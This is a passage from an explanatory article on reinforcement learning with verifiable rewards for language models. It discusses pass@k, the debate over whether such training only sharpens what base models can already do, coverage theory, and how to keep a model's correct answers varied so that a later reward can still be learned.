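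The engineers could instead change the checker so that it rejects programs with loops, and continue training the model. This takes many more answers and updates, but afterwards nobody has to ask for programs without loops. Further training also suits rewards that are easier to measure than to explain, such as a program's speed on a particular machine.

A new reward has no effect on training if the model never samples an answer that earns it, as with the sword the agent never reached. If a correct answer has probability $p$, a group of $n$ sampled answers contains at least one correct answer with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 16$, this is about 1.6 per cent, and over twenty such groups it rises to 27 per cent. If $p$ is one in a million, the chance over twenty groups is 0.03 per cent.

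Sampling is therefore the model's exploration. Picking tokens at random would almost never produce a correct answer, because almost every sequence of tokens is nonsense. Yue and colleagues argue that the model's existing habits make sensible answers likely but also make it hard to find a correct answer of an unfamiliar kind. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a range of open base models (models before any reinforcement learning) and reports that training fails unless the difficulty of the problems closely matches the base model's ability to explore.

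Engineers can make a reward easier to find by giving partial credit, such as a point for each test passed. They can also combine reward training with an instruction that makes the desired behaviour more likely. If an instruction raises the probability of a correct loop-free program from 0.001 to 0.05, a group of 16 attempts will contain at least one such program 56 per cent of the time. Because the model learns from its own answers, the answers it produces affect which behaviour training can reward.

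### Pass@k and the case for sharpening

To find out what a model can do with many attempts, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If a model has written $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the probability that a random selection of $k$ of them includes a correct one.

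Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.01 per cent. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from over 99 to 51 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it during training.

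| Training steps | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems. A model trained with RLVR solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce, an effect researchers call sharpening. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did let the model solve problems the base model could not.

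The table supports this more for long training than for short training. Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely changed, and most of the drop in pass@256 came later.

### ProRL and problems the base model fails

The best-known contrary evidence is ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. According to *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), ProRL penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy and periodically resets that copy so that exploration can continue. ProRL's defenders argue that sharpening is typical only of subjects the base model already knows well, and that training can add much more in other subjects.

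Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested this by sampling thousands of answers per question. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, 39 of them outside maths, but failed 175 that the base model solved. Chance can't explain this difference, because gains and losses would be about equal if the two models were equally likely to solve each question.

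On one hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's first version solved 96 per cent of problems at the first attempt and the base model solved 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts tested. This is evidence that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, though only on a small part of the test.

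In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) tested only whether trained models could solve problems that their base models could not. They collected school-level maths problems that small open models had failed in 1,024 attempts, then gave each trained model 1,024 attempts at the ones its own base model had failed. The two versions of ProRL solved 7.8 and 9.6 per cent of these problems, and Skywork-OR1, whose training encouraged more exploration, solved 21 per cent. Two distilled models solved 59 and 66 per cent, although they started from different base models.

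Some of these gains may be luck. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36 per cent chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and would probably succeed at least once in another 1,024 attempts. The gains should therefore be measured against the base model's score on a second set of attempts, which may be above zero.

### Replies about what the numbers mean

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. For a problem with success probability $p$, raising $p$ slightly improves pass@k at the rate

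$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

At $p = 1/8$ and $k = 256$, this is practically zero, because the model is already almost certain to succeed at least once. Further training on such problems can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of answers. In their experiment, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

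They also updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, so an update can make those answers less likely and leave more probability for others, including the correct one. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The result is the most convincing reply to Yue and colleagues because it comes from changing the training, not from reinterpreting the score.

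However, their claim that one success in eight means a problem is practically solved is too strong. A problem with $p = 0.001$ will occasionally produce a lucky success, but its pass@256 is only 23 per cent. That success may still be the most useful one in the run.

Another objection is that base models guess. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that they often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and uses another model to check the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's reasoning for the 25 hardest problems it solved on one benchmark, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Guessing probably inflates some maths scores but doesn't explain the whole effect.

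The same result can support either side. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model on a set of school maths problems at 13 checkpoints of its RLVR training. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They see this as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but by Yue and colleagues' test, a rise in pass@256 is a sign that training expanded what the model can solve.

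Pass@k can show whether a model solves more or fewer problems with a given number of attempts. Repeated failure doesn't prove that an answer was impossible, since a language model gives almost every answer some probability, and 1,024 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. For redirection, it is more useful to know how often the model will earn the new reward during training. Engineers can estimate that before training by running the new checker on the base model's answers.

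### Long solutions from more reliable steps

Sharpening existing skills may also give a model new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of a correct solution falls exponentially with its length. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 80 per cent, it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains a success rises from 1.6 to 84 per cent. The model has only become better at steps it already knew, but it now receives the reward often enough to learn from it.

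Experiments suggest that this works best when a task combines familiar parts in a familiar way. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models that learned to combine numbers to reach a target also succeeded with more numbers and with arrangements they hadn't practised. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that success on new combinations of programming skills rose from nearly zero to 60 to 70 per cent, but remained almost zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found only limited gains on combined maths skills.

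The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the model's earlier training. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model trained on two operations separately but never together scored 0 per cent on tasks that combined them, and GRPO didn't help. GRPO did improve performance when the earlier training included a modest share of combined tasks.

### What poor coverage costs

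Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a theoretical account of why the base model matters. They assume that training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two policies are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under this objective, the coverage coefficient is

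$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

A large $C$ means the base model rarely gives an answer that the best policy gives often. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the base model gives that answer with probability 0.001, the best policy gives it 96 per cent of the time, so $C$ is about 957. If the base model's probability is one in a million, the best policy gives the answer only 2 per cent of the time, because the penalty outweighs the reward.

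Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm must draw at least about

$$\min\left\{C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

answers from the model, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The exceptions are algorithms that check a large share of all possible answers, and problems with few features. However, the number of answers that need a reward can be much smaller. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many answers but asks for rewards only when their features differ enough from those it has already scored. This would help most when a person has to judge each answer, since computing time is cheaper than the person's.

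The result assumes a simplified model in which only the last layer changes, so it doesn't predict how much compute a real training run needs. It also applies only to algorithms that find answers by sampling. Training on worked solutions from a person or a stronger model avoids that search, which is consistent with the better results from distillation.

Exploring step by step can also reduce the computation needed. In the ten-step example, the model produces a complete correct solution about once in 1,000 attempts, but it gets each step right half the time. Foster and colleagues prove that, under an extra assumption about the best policy, the computation can depend on coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers.

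### When correct answers become too similar

Training on one reward can make the next one harder to find. Suppose a model answers a programming prompt with a correct loop 20 per cent of the time, a correct loop-free program 5 per cent of the time, and a wrong program otherwise. Both correct programs earn a reward of 1. If each of the three has its own adjustable score, exact gradient training raises the score of each correct program in proportion to its current probability, so the loop's lead over the loop-free program grows even though neither is better.

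When the model reaches 99 per cent accuracy, the loop-free program's probability has fallen from 5 to 1.9 per cent. If the engineers now reward only loop-free programs, a group of 16 programs contains a loop-free one 26 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent before training. If they had continued training to 99.9 per cent accuracy, the figure would be 9 per cent.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) measures this loss by the effective number of different correct solutions, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's choice among them. In the example, this number falls from 1.65 to 1.10. The model can still write the loop-free program, but does so less often. Moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones doesn't count as a loss under this definition.

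Uncertainty about single tokens is a poor substitute for this measure. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL raised average token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of the model's final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The answers became less varied even as the wording became more so, partly because more of the answers were correct.

Most of the evidence on how well a model learns a second reward is indirect, because the pass@k results above use the same kind of reward as the training. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that lost diversity can limit later training. This differs from loss of plasticity, since the network may still learn well from a rewarded answer if it ever writes one. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that answers become more alike on prompts used in training than on others,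 so a second reward may be easier to learn on new prompts.

### Keeping other answers available

Several studies have measured ways to limit the loss.

| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Sample more randomly after training (Yue and colleagues) | Slightly better pass@k, but still below the base model |
| 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 (Yue and colleagues) | Slightly higher pass@128, after a shorter run |
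| Small penalty for leaving the base model (Yue and colleagues) | Similar pass@1, much lower pass@128 |
| Stop after 5 passes through the data instead of 20 (Chen and colleagues) | Pass@1 of 37.3 instead of 37.7, pass@256 of 75.2 instead of 70.6 |
| Train on worked solutions instead of rewards (Wu and colleagues, Minerva) | Pass@1 of 36.0 instead of 40.8, pass@256 of 66.9 instead of 55.1 |

Stopping early looks like the best option, since it loses almost no accuracy and saves computation. The penalty's result is surprising, because staying close to the base model should preserve its variety, but it comes from one setting in one experiment. Sampling more randomly during training only postpones the decline, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

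Other methods change the reward used in training. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes work that optimises pass@k directly. With $k = 16$, the formula above gives a weight of about 16 to a problem with $p = 0.001$ and 0.0005 to one with $p = 0.5$, so training concentrates on rare successes. Chen and colleagues' own method, which estimates how much each problem can still add to pass@k, improved average pass@k across a wide range of $k$.

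These methods mainly protect answers the model can already give. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) says that its remedy doesn't discover solutions missing from the base model. If engineers expect the reward to change, the simplest precaution is to keep a copy of the base model's weights. They can then run the new checker on answers from both the base model and the trained model, and start training from whichever earns the new reward more often.
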